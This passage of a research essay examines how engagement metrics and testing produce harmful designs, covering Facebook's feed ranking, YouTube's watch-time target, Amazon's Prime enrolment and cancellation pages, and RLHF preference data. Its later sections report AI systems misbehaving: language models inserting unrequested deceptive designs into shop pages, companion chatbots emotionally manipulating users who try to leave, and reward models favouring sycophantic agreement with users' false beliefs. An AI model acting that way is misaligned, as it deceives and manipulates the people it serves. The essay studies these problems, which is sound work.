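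"Does Facebook reward outrage?", a research memo from that November, found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts carrying them had more negative comments. It found the same problem across 13 other publishers and sites. This correlation can't show whether anger attracted readers or more readers led to more angry comments. The author thought it was enough to act on, and warned that the company could "be idle and keep feeding users fast-food" for only so long.

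By April 2019 Facebook's researchers had heard much the same from politicians. The social-media team of a Polish party estimated that the new ranking had pushed its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents, but "you use what works". Similar complaints came from Taiwan and India. These claims come from unnamed people who had reason to blame the algorithm rather than themselves. But the Polish team's admission was unflattering, and parties in several countries gave similar accounts.

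Those complaints also point to an effect that the covariance result leaves out. People who write for a feed want readers and notice what does well, so after Facebook gave more prominence to the angry posts it already had, publishers and parties wrote more of them.

### The emoji and the billion-point posts

Much of the argument inside Facebook was about the "angry" emoji. In 2018 the company cut the weight of every emoji reaction in its feed ranking from five likes to four. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news and on political and health misinformation. By July some staff wanted to cut the weight of several reactions to that of a like or to nothing, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out", because the plan meant treating some emotions as worth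 more than others. The objection was serious because, as staff pointed out, anger is a "core human emotion" and protest movements against corrupt regimes may depend on it.

In 2020 Facebook first cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, then in September cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. According to the company's data scientists, users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and their level of activity did not change. So the weight on "angry", which staff had argued over for years, seems to have had no business value by the time Facebook removed it. According to the July proposal for the cut, staff consulted the communications department about whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

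Reason (2021) objects that "love" reactions carried the same weight as "angry" ones and that people used "love" about 25 times as often, 11 billion times a week against 429 million. In total, then, the extra weight did far more for posts that people loved, which is a fair correction to the headlines. But a total can hide what happens in one part of a product, as it did in the experiment with the gullible 2% of users. Angry reactions to political and health posts were concentrated on the bad ones, so the extra weight promoted posts that other Facebook staff were trying to demote.

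Those staff worked on "integrity", the company's name for improving the quality and trustworthiness of what people see. When Facebook's software classified a post as bad, it could cut the post's score in half. An average post scored a few hundred, so halving its score was usually enough to push it far down the feed. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Halving a score of a billion still left it far above average, and bringing it down to 300 would take about 22 halvings. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

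Because predicted responses raise a post's score, the penalty was weakest on the posts predicted to do best. Some weights were also very large. To encourage people to stream live video, Facebook gave it a weight of up to 600, which it capped at 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

### Choices made with the cost in view

Until April 2020, there were several warnings but few recorded decisions by top executives. That changed when Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, briefed Zuckerberg on possible fixes. One was to change the use of "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that the system predicted people would share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Facebook was already removing the boost from political and health posts, where early tests had shown that this reduced false content, and Stepanov's team wanted to remove it more widely.

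Stepanov wrote to colleagues afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." If Stepanov's summary is accurate, the person with the most power over the feed had heard the harm described and had said he wouldn't accept a material loss of MSI to reduce it.

MSI began as a proxy metric for good relationships between users, but it had also become a guardrail metric for repairs to the problems it had caused. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a plan for countries at risk of violence, includes a similar test. It sets out three ways to slow the spread of inflammatory posts, including removing downstream MSI from all content. The team planned to try them for a month on 3% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with another 1% as a comparison group. It would measure the effect on inflammatory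 content and misinformation, and also on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". Measuring a fix's effect on growth is sensible, but it becomes a problem if a small drop is enough to stop the fix, and the plan doesn't set a threshold.

In November 2020, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reported that Facebook had asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to rate a post "bad for the world" if it had reached many people. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts would get that rating and moved them down the feed. Objectionable content became less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often.

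The first version's results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," according to the internal summary, so the team tried a second version that covered more posts but demoted them less strongly. This version left more objectionable material in the feed but did not reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

Facebook knew the trade-off when it made this choice. Its staff had measured both sides, and the company launched the version that did not reduce visits. The decision is defensible, because "bad for the world" was a model's prediction of how users would answer a survey, and people who open the app less may also miss news from their friends. Roose and colleagues give no figure for the lost visits, so outsiders can't tell whether Facebook avoided a large loss or a trivial one.

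The company's spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that no change to the feed is "solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the newspaper's sources had no authority over decisions. His reply doesn't contradict the internal summary, which is about visits, not time spent, and allows for other reasons.

Facebook could change its feed quickly when it wanted to. In the same month, as false claims about the US election spread, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to the company's quality scores for news publishers. Mainstream outlets rose in the feed and highly partisan pages fell. Staff asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but executives said they had never planned to make the change permanent.

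### Facebook's defence

A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", since the feed had always counted likes, comments and shares. She said that a "significant amount of internal and external research" lay behind it, and that Facebook had tested it at three different strengths on some of its users before the launch. The documents show that Facebook did do research. But publishers and parties have little reason to change what they write when only a fraction of their readers see the new ranking, so the tests would have missed the shift that the Polish party later described.

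The company also answered that partisan division has older causes. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," it said, citing research showing that some divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a good reply to anyone who blames MSI for polarisation as such, but the internal memos contained a narrower claim about what the feed promoted and what people posted as a result.

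Experiments during the 2020 election campaign, for which Meta opened its internal data to academics, partly support the company. They found little evidence that feed algorithms cause polarisation, Reason reports. People who switched to a feed in date order liked it less, spent much less time on it and saw more untrustworthy content, according to Tech Policy Press, which argues that such a feed isn't a reasonable alternative. So removing the ranking altogether would probably have made some things worse. But the experiments changed the feeds of individual users after MSI had been in place for two years. Everyone else kept the ranked feed, and the people writing for it had the same incentives as before, so the experiments can't measure how much MSI had changed what they wrote.

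In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Zuckerberg and the board later chose the most drastic of several options, telling the company to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*. Comments still affect ranking, as Meta predicts whether a post will start a "back and forth discussion".

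### YouTube's billion hours

YouTube used to recommend videos that attracted clicks. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on one promising thumbnail after another and find only fans talking about the match in their bedrooms, yet each click counted as a success. In September 2011 Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the site's recommendations, emailed its leaders: "All other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time." *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* quotes this line from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. YouTube switched from clicks to watch time on 15 March 2012, according to Business Insider. Views immediately fell by 20%, YouTube later disclosed, but the company kept the new metric.

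YouTube also told the public that it wanted long viewing. In a post called *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, it argued that people who watch more are happier with what they have found, and that longer viewing creates more chances to earn revenue. It compared the 4 billion hours people watched on its site each month with the several hours of television that an average household watches each day, and concluded that it had a lot of growing to do.

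That autumn, YouTube's leaders set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about 20% of the time people spend watching television, Efrati reports in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*. Susan Wojcicki, who took over as chief executive in 2014, said the target gave the technical staff "a North Star". YouTube reached it in October 2016, helped by 150 small changes that each added about 0.2% to watch time, according to Shortform's summary of Doerr's book. Compounded, those gains come to about 35%. The team checked how each decision affected watch time and sometimes gave up a little of it for better videos.

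*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company said its focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. A former engineer described a proposal to stop recommending videos that came close to breaking the site's rules. According to The Verge Today's account of a Bloomberg investigation, YouTube rejected the proposal in 2016 and adopted something similar in January 2019. If the engineer is right, someone at YouTube considered a remedy for this side effect and turned it down while the company was still pursuing its billion-hour target.

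YouTube disputes that such videos were good for business. It says it has no evidence that "borderline" content, its term for videos that nearly break its rules, is more engaging on average. When it demoted sensational tabloid videos, a step it first took in 2015, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Like Facebook's zero weight for "angry", this result suggests that a company can keep a harmful trait in its product for years without gaining much from it. It also makes the 2016 rejection harder to explain as simply an attempt to increase watch time.

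YouTube came to doubt that watch time was a sufficient measure. From 2016 it adjusted its recommendations to "focus on satisfaction", using shares, likes and surveys. In the surveys, viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and only time spent on videos rated four or five counts as "valued watchtime". Few viewers respond, so a model predicts how the rest would have answered, and YouTube checks the predictions against survey answers left out of the model's training.

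Star ratings are also flawed, because viewers can be satisfied with videos that are harmful or false. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw that the latest videos of Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. YouTube acknowledges the problem, giving the example of people who report being very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat.

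So in 2019 YouTube added a rule that overrides satisfaction. Human evaluators judge videos by published guidelines, with experts such as doctors for medical claims. A model trained on their verdicts classifies videos across the site, and the system demotes those classified as borderline. People therefore had to describe the unwanted trait in words before the software could select against it. YouTube says the change cut the time Americans spent on recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to by 70%.

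Independent researchers have had trouble measuring the side effects. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets, automated accounts that stand in for viewers. Audits that follow recommendations blindly have found that the recommendations lean towards one political side, which makes the recommender at least partly responsible, but real people don't follow recommendations blindly. Studies that tracked real viewers for months found that, on average, they did not watch more radical videos over time or as a session went on, and that what they watched closely matched what they looked for elsewhere online. Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* describes research in which most users never saw hateful videos, though the site could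 still strengthen the echo chambers of those who did.

The popular idea that ordinary viewers slide steadily into extremism therefore has little support, though a smaller effect on people already inclined that way remains plausible. Outsiders can't easily measure the platform's influence, because a viewing history mixes what a person wanted with what the platform offered, as Brookings explains. The algorithm also keeps changing, so an audit made after 2019 can't show what YouTube recommended during the four years when it was trying to reach a billion hours of viewing a day.

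## Are dark patterns designed on purpose or selected by testing?

When a cancellation page wears customers out, people naturally suppose that someone at the company wanted it to, because the company wrote every word and placed every button. A company that runs a feed can at least blame what other people have posted.

The term "dark pattern" suggests that someone designed it on purpose. Harry Brignull coined it in 2010 for tricks that get people to buy or sign up for things they didn't mean to. Some researchers use a separate word, "antipattern", for designs that affect users in ways nobody intended, as Mathur and colleagues note in *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019). Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, argues that a dark pattern can be accidental, because a user facing a broken "unsubscribe" button doesn't care whether anyone meant it to break. That is reasonable from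 the user's point of view, but a company that wants to get rid of dark patterns has to know where they come from. Telling designers not to create them won't help if the company's A/B tests keep selecting them.

### Drawn, tested or bought

The simplest explanation for dark patterns is that people design them on purpose. A manager wants fewer cancellations, so a designer moves the cancel button somewhere hard to find. The rival explanation is that a team tests many colours, sizes and wordings and keeps whichever gets the most sign-ups, without asking why it worked. Teams do test such small details. One at Google tried 41 shades of blue.

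Suppose an online shop tests two buttons, showing each to 10,000 customers. Both start a free trial that later becomes a paid subscription. The first reads "Start free trial", and 300 people press it, all knowing what it does. The second reads "Continue with free delivery", and 400 people press it, 150 of them by mistake. Presses rise by a third, but the number of people who knowingly chose the trial falls from 300 to 250. The team may sincerely believe it has found a better description of the offer.

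Experiments by Luguri and Strahilevitz support the view that testing selects dark patterns. Both mild and aggressive dark patterns raised sign-ups, so a firm that judged its tests only by sign-ups would keep either kind. In a post preserved in axbom's Twitter archive, Strahilevitz wrote that dark patterns are "presumably proliferating" because firms' secret tests have shown that they maximise profit. This is an inference, since outsiders almost never see those tests.

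A false statement in an interface is better evidence of design than a lopsided layout, though, because testing can only select from the variants it is given. A team that varies the size of its buttons could arrive at a barely visible "no thanks" link by accident. But someone has to program a clock that counts down to the end of an offer that never ends, and that person either knows that the price will stay the same at zero or hasn't bothered to check. The team can then test whether ten minutes or fifteen sells more.

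The person who designed a dark pattern may not work for the company that uses it. Mathur and colleagues crawled 11,286 English-language shopping sites and found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of them, or about 11%, according to *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022). Deceptive countdown clocks appeared on 140 sites. The researchers also found vendors that sell ready-made dark patterns, which a shop can add with a few lines of code. A shopkeeper who installs a vendor's countdown clock has neither designed nor tested it. If the vendor explained that the deadline was false, the shopkeeper accepted the deception. Otherwise, the only person who chose it may be someone outside the shop.

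A crawl records finished pages, so it can't show whether a pattern was designed on purpose or selected by testing. It also doesn't settle how common the patterns are. *Mobilizing Research and Regulatory Action on Dark Patterns and Deceptive Design Practices* cites a 2022 report for the European Commission that found at least one on 97% of the most popular websites and apps in the EU. The difference between 11% and 97% probably comes more from what the researchers looked at and counted than from any change in the web.

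*Rules Of Engagement* (2022), a paper about conversational interfaces, cites earlier research for the point that dark patterns emerge from the constraints practitioners work under. A designer with a sign-up target, an impatient manager and a template to copy may never face a clear choice about whether to deceive anyone. But some designers at Amazon saw that choice clearly and described it in writing.

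### How Amazon kept people in Prime

Prime is Amazon's subscription for faster delivery, video and other services. In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon over how customers joined and left Prime. Much of what follows comes from the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), which quotes internal documents the agency selected to make its case. Amazon settled before a jury could judge the complaint's claims.

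Amazon called its online cancellation process Iliad. It launched the process in 2016 and barely changed it in the United States for nearly seven years. A customer on the main website opened a menu, found "Prime Membership" as the eleventh item in the third column, opened "Manage Membership" and clicked "End Membership". That didn't end the membership. It led to three more pages:

1. The first page reminded customers which benefits they had used and linked to films, music and deals. Following a link took them out of the process.
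2. The second offered other ways to pay, such as an annual plan or a student discount.
3. The third offered five options, including a pause and a reminder. Only the last, "End Now", cancelled at once.

The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in the cancellation process, compared with one or two clicks to join. On a phone, cancelling took at least eight pages.

Somebody clearly intended Iliad to keep customers. According to the US District Court's *Order* (2025), an internal document gave its goal as improving Amazon's ability to "retain members who attempt to cancel their membership". The FTC says Amazon measured Iliad's success by the number of cancellations it prevented. It is less obvious that anyone intended the process to be confusing, because an honest reminder or a discount also retains people. But many customers who started to cancel and didn't finish used no Prime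 benefits for the next 90 days, which makes it unlikely that the first page had persuaded them to stay.

The button labels support the same conclusion. On the first page, customers had to press a button with a label such as "Cancel My Benefits", which only took them to the second page. After the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon changed the label to "Continue to Cancel" in 2021, but kept the old one in the United States until October 2022.

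The sign-up pages had a different history. During checkout, Amazon showed shoppers a large orange button with words such as "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", which enrolled them in Prime. To refuse, they had to find a small link that might read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". Designers call this wording confirmshaming because it makes people feel foolish for declining. Amazon's own researchers reported in 2018 that some customers missed the link and others didn't realise that the button would enrol them. Some people who cancelled gave the reason "I did not mean to sign up for Amazon Prime", but the number is blacked out in the public version of the complaint.

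Staff then tested a clearer page. They relabelled the button "Start your 30-day FREE trial", changed the link to "No Thanks" and moved the price out of the small print, and sign-ups fell. In September 2018, executives discussed how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. The Prime organisation, which Amazon judged by its subscriber numbers, opposed any change that would reduce them. Shopping Design, which Amazon judged partly by how many customer frustrations it removed, wanted the changes but had no authority over the page, and Prime ended the project.

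The honest page had lost the test, as the selection account predicts, but the people who ran the test knew why. In 2019 they took the argument to Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice-president. Everyone at the meeting read in a memo that "customers sign up without knowing they did". Neil Lindsay, who then ran Prime, raised the idea of making it as easy to decline Prime as to join, which he called "scary". According to the FTC, Grandinetti told the team to improve the page only "while not hurting signups".

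In 2020 staff tried again, with a memo explaining why their proposals kept failing. Amazon had used A/B tests to compare every proposed change with the existing page, counting sign-ups and paying members. Because the existing page enrolled some people by mistake, any page that prevented those mistakes looked like a failure. Staff called the result a "clarity debt" and asked leaders whether they would accept "an initial membership hit to reset our clarity baseline".

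Lindsay agreed at first. In September 2020 Amazon gave shoppers a proper "No thanks" button, a visible price and a sign-up button that mentioned Prime or a free trial. Sign-ups fell, as expected, and by November it was clear that Prime would miss its financial goals. In December Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, the vice-president for Prime, decided to go back to the old page for good. Two weeks later some staff asked Ghani to revisit the decision. Ghani told Lindsay in January that the September changes were close to the "minimum bar" but had a "significant negative impact". Lindsay replied that he might "land in the same place", but the press and possible regulation worried him.

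The FTC demanded information in March 2021, and within two months Amazon decided to change both processes. Amazon gave American customers a two-page version of Iliad in the spring of 2023, shortly before the lawsuit.

Amazon disputed this account. Several employees testified that only a few customers joined by accident, and the executives testified that they had worked constantly to improve the service and didn't think the pages were deceptive. The company also presented evidence that customers could easily find and complete Iliad, that other subscription services used similar processes, and that people could cancel by phone, chat or email. The comparison with other services is a reasonable point about what customers expect, but the processes would also be similar if every company had copied the same deceptive design.

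Judge John Chun of the US District Court left a jury to decide whether Iliad was simple and whether the sign-up terms were clear. But he ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. He also ruled that Lindsay and Ghani would be personally liable for any violations that the FTC proved, because they controlled the pages and had repeatedly received reports of the problems. An internal document described unintended enrolment as "an unspoken cancer" that the company needed to correct. The evidence about Grandinetti was more mixed, since Prime didn't report directly to him until 2021.

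The trial began on 22 September 2025, and the parties settled on its fourth day. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, the FTC announced. It must also show a clear button for declining Prime and let people cancel by the same method they used to join. Lindsay and Ghani paid nothing but must comply with the order for three years, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). The case against Grandinetti was dismissed, Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions* reports. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, and the $2.5 billion total equals about 33 hours of its sales, according to Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members*.

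On the four-grade scale, Iliad's power to retain people was intended. If the complaint quotes the documents fairly, the confusing sign-up page was accepted by December 2020 at the latest, when two executives who could fix it had seen the fix work and reversed it. How the page first became confusing is still unclear, though by 2020 it hardly mattered. A designer may have drawn it that way, or successive tests may have removed whatever made it clear, since the FTC says that Amazon regularly tested new designs for the page.

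Outsiders could easily have graded the page "unnoticed". In the first year of its inquiry, the FTC received fewer than 9,000 documents, from eight of the roughly 500 employees who might have had relevant ones. It learned how much it was missing when current and former Amazon staff leaked material to Business Insider. The FTC accuses Amazon of marking memos as confidential legal advice when they weren't. In June 2025, *Order granting FTC's Motion for Sanctions* (Chun, 2025) made Amazon pay some of the FTC's costs over documents it had produced late, but didn't decide whether the company had acted in bad faith.

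### Shop pages from a language model

Amazon had designers who could object. A small shop may now ask a language model to build its pages, and the model may add a dark pattern that the shopkeeper never asked for. Krauß, McGill and colleagues found that ChatGPT did this without warning when people asked it for ordinary shop pages ("ChatGPT Implements Unsolicited Deceptive Designs in Generated Websites Without Warning", cited in *SusBench*, 2025).

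*Deception at Scale* (2025) tested four language models by having them generate 1,080 components of shopping sites, such as a search box or a page for managing a membership. Annotators counted a design as deceptive only if at least two of them agreed. They found at least one deceptive design in 603 components, or 56%, and two or more in 31%. DeepSeek's components had fewer deceptive designs, as did search features, which offer fewer opportunities for deception. Forty-seven designs used guilt or a sense of loss, particularly to discourage people from cancelling a membership.

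The models also gave reasons for their designs. One explanation for a red colour scheme was that it would "create urgency or excitement to attract clicks and boost sales". That sentence would be good evidence of intended pressure in a human designer's notes, but it is much weaker evidence here, because a model that has learned to imitate shop pages has probably also learned to imitate how people justify them. The shopkeeper may also have read neither the explanation nor the code.

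So a dark pattern can now appear without anyone drawing it, testing it or buying it. The likely source is the web pages that models are trained on, many of which were built by people under pressure to sell. With deceptive designs in more than half of the components, a shop that tests a few generated versions of a page will usually have some among them. If it keeps the version with the most sign-ups, it can generate and select a deceptive design without anyone thinking about deception.

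### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

A chatbot can use dark patterns in conversation as well as in the pages it builds. *DarkBench* (2025) is a set of test prompts for finding such patterns in language models, so that developers can reduce them. The paper acknowledges that its creators' views shaped what counted as a dark pattern, and warns that someone could use the test to train a model towards the patterns. A high score does not show how a model acquired them.

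The makers of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have an obvious reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined how six of these apps responded when a user tried to leave. They had GPT play a human user. After the companion's fourth reply, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the response. They collected 200 responses from each app, 1,200 in all, and checked them by hand for emotional manipulation.

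The researchers sorted the manipulative responses into six types. Some companions implied that the user was hurting them by leaving, or hinted at something the user would miss. Others pressed the user with questions, or ignored the goodbye and kept talking. One app did not manipulate users at all, so a companion can evidently work without these tactics. The transcripts don't show whether that company forbade them or just trained its chatbot on something else.

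They don't help with the other five either. Suppose a companion replies to a goodbye with "You're leaving already? I was about to tell you something." Someone at the company may have written that line, or an instruction to keep the user talking. The model may have learned the line from fiction, where people who are fond of each other often ask each other to stay. Training on ratings or conversation length may have made it more common. On Character.ai, one of the apps in the study, users write the characters themselves, so a user may have described this one as clingy. The researchers picked from popular chatbots on that app and two others, and clinginess may have helped make some of those chatbots popular.

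Outsiders can narrow down the cause a little by comparing conversations. If the same sentence appears word for word in hundreds of them, someone probably wrote it. If very different characters on one app all plead in similar ways, the cause is more likely to be the shared model or the company's instructions than any one character. But varied wording doesn't rule out a deliberate choice, because one line of instructions can produce many different pleas. To tell an instruction from a learned habit, outsiders would need the instructions, the training data and the records of which versions the company tested and kept. Companies rarely publish all three.

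Occasionally a product's settings show that its maker knew about a pattern. Goedecke describes a milder habit in which chatbots end their answers with an enticing offer to do something else. GPT-5 did this so often that it came with a setting to turn it off. However the habit began, someone at OpenAI must have described it to build that setting.

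## How do people's ratings become a chatbot's manners?

Developers collect people's ratings because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls preference data "the proxy signal we use to tune our models". Several people make small decisions about that data before the chatbot is trained on it, and few of those decisions are about manners.

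In an invented example, a rater has to choose between two answers to a gardener who writes, "I never water the lawn at noon, because the drops burn the grass like little lenses. Right?" Answer A says the gardener is quite right and adds a neat list of watering tips. Answer B correctly says this is a myth, but adds that watering early does waste less water.

### From the prompt to the vote

Collecting ratings starts with someone writing a prompt. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, a public website where users write their own prompts and vote for one of two anonymous models, a tie or neither. One public release contains 135,634 of these votes. For HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, paid crowdworkers act as the users. The developer chooses the website or the contractor, but the topics depend largely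 on who takes part. If few participants mention a false belief, the data will contain few examples of correcting one.

Next, the developer needs two answers that differ. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those that raters express in it. If both answers agreed with the gardener, no vote could show whether people would rather be corrected. Raters for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, got the same instructions but compared different kinds of answers. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, so they differed in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's came from a single model, prompted for four answers with "diverse values", so they differed in content but had much the same style. When a team chooses how to sample answers, it also chooses which manners raters can judge,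 probably without thinking of it that way.

The guidelines tell raters what to look for, often in very general terms. HH-RLHF, for example, asked for the more helpful answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters can share the same values and still disagree about what "helpful" means. When each answer has strengths and weaknesses, raters tend to judge by whichever quality they notice. In the gardener's case, anyone can see A's tidy list, but only someone who knows about lawns can see that it is wrong. The paper suggests asking separately whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written. If a developer asks only for a single overall vote, the raters have to decide how much a mistake should count against a pleasant tone.

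Raters may also be tired or upset. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stressful working conditions could change which answers raters prefer. The effects of individual raters' good and bad days should roughly cancel out over thousands of votes, but they won't if a whole team works under the same strain for months. Checking that raters agree with each other won't reveal the problem, because their preferences will all have shifted together.

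This is a hypothesis, and the paper does not measure this effect. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, though the same workers may also compare chatbot answers. Outsiders would struggle to check the hypothesis because preference datasets usually record the prompt, the answers and the vote, but not the rater's workload, breaks or previous tasks.

### From votes to a reward score

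The vote for A or B doesn't come with a reason. To turn many such votes into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Suppose 62 of 100 raters prefer A. The gap between the two rewards that fits these votes is the natural logarithm of 62/38, or about 0.5. If 88 of 100 preferred A, the gap would be about 2, and if the raters split evenly, it would be zero. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing. In the worked example of the covariance result, a gap of 0.5 raised the share of flattering answers from 20% to 29% in one round of training.

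*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia) asks which votes produce a gap in favour of agreement. For a given prompt, they are the votes on mixed pairs, which set an answer that agrees with the user's false belief against one that corrects it. A vote between two agreeing answers shows only which kind of agreement people like better. The paper therefore defines a bias statistic on mixed pairs alone:

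bias = average of log(P / (1 − P))

P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in a pair, and the logarithm is the reward gap that would produce that share under the Bradley–Terry model. If the bias is positive, agreeing answers get a higher reward on average.

Agreeing answers can win most of the votes and still get a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose they win 60% of the votes in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth because the agreeing answer is so dangerous. They still win 54% of all votes. But in log-odds, the nine pairs contribute +0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.60, so the average is −0.09 and the reward slightly favours correction. The result assumes that the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly. If it can't, we can be sure that agreement gets the higher reward only if the bias is larger than the model's error.

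The chatbot is biased towards whatever the user believes, so it can agree with people on opposite sides of the same question. A developer won't remove this bias by balancing left-wing and right-wing prompts.

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models score agreement higher than correction. They took questions with known answers and added either a wrong suggestion from the user ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored all 128. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This happened slightly more often with the challenges than with the suggestions.

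The reward models preferred answers that corrected the mistake on most prompts, but not reliably. These were factual questions, where a reward model is most likely to recognise an error, and it may do worse on questions about a user's marriage or business plan. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately requested the agreeing answers. If a chatbot rarely agrees with mistakes unprompted, training has few such answers to reinforce.

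Finally, the developer trains the chatbot on the scores. Someone decides how strongly the scores should change the model, how many rounds to run, and how much weight to give the scores relative to other rewards, such as one for correctness. Repeated rounds can exaggerate the preferences already in the data, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*. In the methods they examined, a model writes new answers, an automatic judge picks the better ones, and the model trains on those picks before writing the next batch. With each round, the mix of qualities behind the preferred answers moved further from the mix in the original data.

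### What the votes reward

An early audit, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model correctly predicted the human votes from these features 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

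Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people voted for, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but even an effect that small can add up over repeated rounds. A 56–44 split gives a reward gap of about 0.24, and under the idealised assumptions of the earlier example, five rounds at that gap would raise a trait's share of answers from 20% to about 45%.

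Sharma and colleagues also tested people and the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the mistake above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe, because the crowdworkers had no internet access and the researchers had picked each false answer from 4,096 attempts, but a well-trained chatbot may also become very good at sounding right.

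Movva and colleagues looked for preferences without choosing the features in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a model that breaks complicated data into a few recurring features, on the differences between paired answers, and had a language model describe each feature. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, and adjusted for answer length. The table shows how much some features changed an answer's chance of being preferred.

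| Feature of the answer | Dataset | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold text | Chatbot Arena | +19 |
| Paragraphs instead of bullet points | Community Alignment | −48 |
| Optimism that leaves out criticism | Community Alignment | +12 |
| Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| A definite, unqualified answer | Reddit | +8 |
| Definite opinions instead of neutrality | PRISM | −8 |
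| Refusing the request | Chatbot Arena | −31 |

People favour lists almost everywhere, but they disagree about much of the rest. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone with jokes, exclamations and emoji, while PRISM's raters disliked that tone more than any other feature in the comparison. Because emoji were grouped with the rest of the tone, this doesn't show their effect alone. People favoured confidence on Reddit and in HH-RLHF, but raters wanted balance on PRISM's contentious topics. A developer who mixes several datasets may not know which of these preferences will prevail.

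A reward model can also learn something from votes that the voters never meant. In Community Alignment, answers lost 34 points for mentioning sustainability, although three-quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. This was probably because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. A reward model trained on those ratings could learn to mark down environmental advice even when someone asks for it. The Arena votes against refusals are more obviously dangerous, because many of the refused requests were harmful. A reward model trained on Arena votes picked the right answer only 8.9% of the time on a safety test, where guessing would have scored 25%.

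The evidence that people prefer longer answers is weaker than often assumed. In the data examined by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which scores how strongly votes favour a trait, found a preference for wordier answers in three datasets, but the score in MultiPref (0.34) was about twice that on the Arena (0.16). The preference for politeness was close to zero on the Arena (0.01) and noticeably stronger in the other two datasets.

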